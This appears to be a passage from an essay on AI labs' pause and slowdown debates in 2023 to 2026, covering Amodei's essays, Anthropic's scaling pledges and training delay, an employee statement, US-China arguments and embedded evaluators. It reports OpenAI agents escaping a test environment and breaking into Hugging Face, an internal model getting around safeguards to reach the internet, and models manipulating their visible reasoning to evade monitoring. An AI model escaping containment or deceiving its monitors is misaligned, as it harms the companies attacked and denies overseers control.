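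Dario Amodei raised a different objection in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because nobody could have said what to do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people to any great extent. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. The researchers Scott Alexander talked to in 2023 would have disagreed, since they already had more than enough to study. Amodei now thinks an extra year or two would be very valuable, because researchers can learn a great deal from current models about how alignment fails.

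By 2025 the Future of Life Institute was asking for a prohibition on superintelligence, not just a pause. AI Safety Newsletter reported that over 50,000 people had signed the institute's new statement calling for the prohibition.

### What companies promised in 2026

Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy committed it to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, whatever its competitors did. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new condition makes sense for a developer that expects its rivals to keep building. But it also makes Anthropic least likely to pause when the race is closest, which is when teams take the fewest precautions in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

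In June, Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

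In late July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that competition discouraged every company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, described them as wanting the means to slow down if it ever became necessary, though they did not ask anyone to do so yet.

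OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording. The signatories included Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann, all of whom had worked on OpenAI's 2020 papers. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi quotes a rough count in which 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed. xAI was missing. The number of signatories soon reached 1,324, according to Willison.

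Zvi thought the cautious wording was wise, because people could sign without agreeing on how large the danger was or whether it was time to act. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought it was too soft. He wrote that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once. The cautious wording also limits what the statement proves, since signers accepted that a slowdown might be needed without giving anything up.

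OpenAI had by then paused some of its training for a more immediate reason. In July its agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, which Altman said had forced the pause. It lasted two weeks and affected only reinforcement learning meant for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In early September OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated as a "critical" cybersecurity risk.

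A few days later OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the essay "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". One reason he gave was that companies check for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but newer models can manipulate that text or do without it. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would be common until shared safety standards were in place, and he wanted auditors, governments and international bodies to enforce them.

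Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Pachocki also thought the best argument for quickly training much smarter models was that people would need them for defence. Kahn calls this circular because it answers the danger of powerful AI with more powerful AI. A defender may need a strong model if attackers already have one, but every developer can use that argument, so it gives each of them a reason to build as well as a reason to slow down.

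OpenAI paused again later that month, after an internal model got around its safeguards and reached the internet without permission. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models, and the Associated Press reported that it would resume training only when confident that it had added enough safeguards. OpenAI later said the pause had hurt its competitive position, according to Yicai's *两大AI巨头同日呼吁放缓AI研发* (2026). The two pauses show that a leading company can stop expensive work for safety without waiting for its rivals. But both followed security failures, and OpenAI judged for itself when it was safe to continue.

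Amodei's September essay went further, with a three-step plan for slowing down before the next failure. First, Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. They would check whether it kept its safety commitments and report incidents, as bank supervisors do in some countries. Second, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need government support because competition law restricts agreements among rivals. The third step was coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step, which didn't depend on anyone else, and OpenAI soon made the same commitment.

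Some critics doubted that the companies meant what they said about regulation. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, New York legislator Alex Bores pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat bills in several states that would require outside audits. A company can sincerely want all its competitors to slow down and still oppose a particular law, but lobbying against audits is hard to reconcile with wanting slowdowns that others can verify.

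### The objection that China won't stop

Grace's guess about ten leaders was first seriously tested in September 2026, when some of the most important leaders agreed with her and others didn't. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need a general slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had held back its own model, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*. His example shows that a company may choose to delay a product, but not that every company will when it could lose the lead by waiting. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement asking for government help.

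President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, the Associated Press reported. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the usual reason: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." He added that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. In terms of Grace's game, Bessent assumes that China will build no matter what the United States does. If he is right, building is the better choice at any risk below 90%. If China would stop when the United States did, a deal can be the better choice under the same payoffs.

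Grace had answered this argument in 2022. She wrote that if the United States would slow down were it not for China, then China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. She also objected to treating Chinese researchers as unreachable. She had recently written to about a thousand machine learning researchers in Asia, and around a hundred had replied much as Americans do. Zvi quotes one response to the July statement, which was that an agreement could begin with just the United States and China, because other countries would follow.

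One side could also slow down alone if the slowdown is shorter than its lead. Amodei thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and he wants to protect the lead with tighter limits on exports of AI chips. Zvi agrees and thinks the lead is even larger. But Epoch AI found that open models were about three months behind the best models, and many of those open models are Chinese. Even if the true lead is somewhat longer, the United States could spend months, not years, on extra safety work. Chip limits might lengthen that time, but they could also make China less willing to cooperate.

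The two governments have started to talk. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei welcomed the reporting hotline and the encouragement of further cooperation. A hotline can keep an accident from becoming a crisis, but it doesn't limit what either country trains or allow either to inspect the other. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude from Trump's and Bessent's statements that the Americans won't pause either.

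Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at the end of September. Amodei says it recommends steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it adds little to the trust the companies already had in one another.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the pre-training of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of data. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that pre-training would begin in January at the earliest. Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the decision, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses. Anthropic had decided that the next generation of models needed better alignment and security than it could yet provide, and would wait longer if it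 wasn't satisfied by January.

The delay lasted at least six weeks. During that time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also fixed over 18,000 internal security problems. The announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's initial public offering, which raised $81.3 billion. The offering left the company unusually able to bear the cost of the delay, but it also brought in new shareholders who might object to the next one.

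Six weeks is a short time even in this field. If training compute grows about fivefold a year, rivals' largest runs would grow by about 20% while Anthropic waited. Ben Cottier estimated that GPT-3 sped up language model work at DeepMind and Google by six months, more than four times the length of this delay. Anthropic will lose less than six weeks of progress, because it didn't stop its smaller research projects, and any better methods from them will be ready when the large runs resume.

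As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants to prevent a cycle in which each AI builds its successor too quickly for people to follow. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he proposed that a future law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. The difference suggests that Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if its competitors had to do the same.

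He offered the delay and the waiting period as experiments, so Anthropic can end them without breaking a promise. They replace only a small part of the pledge Anthropic dropped in February. In early December the delay was still in force, but the waiting period was too new to judge.

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published an essay a few hours after Amodei's. They proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and raising the limit as safety methods improved. Before each increase, developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards for the new level of ability. This resembles Amodei's proposal to block models that pass certain thresholds of ability without matching progress in safety. Amodei didn't specify the thresholds, and wanted a qualified agency to set them. Inspectors could probably check a limit on computing power more easily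 than a limit on ability, but developers could also get around it more easily by improving their training methods.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes people can build it safely. Zvi replied in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei should say whether he would want a pause that included everyone. If so, inspection and a treaty with China could change his mind. But if he would oppose even that pause because he expects the benefits to outweigh the remaining risk, better inspection could get him to slow down but never to stop.

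The evaluators' work is the first practical test of inspection. Anthropic had begun working with them by November, keeping at least part of its September promise. Zvi welcomed the commitments by Anthropic and OpenAI but wrote in December that neither was giving evaluators the full access an employee has, because both companies had intellectual property to protect. An evaluator who can't see a company's best training methods may still be able to confirm that a large run hasn't started, but confirming that the company isn't making faster progress some other way is much harder. No Chinese developer has offered even the limited access that Anthropic and OpenAI allow.
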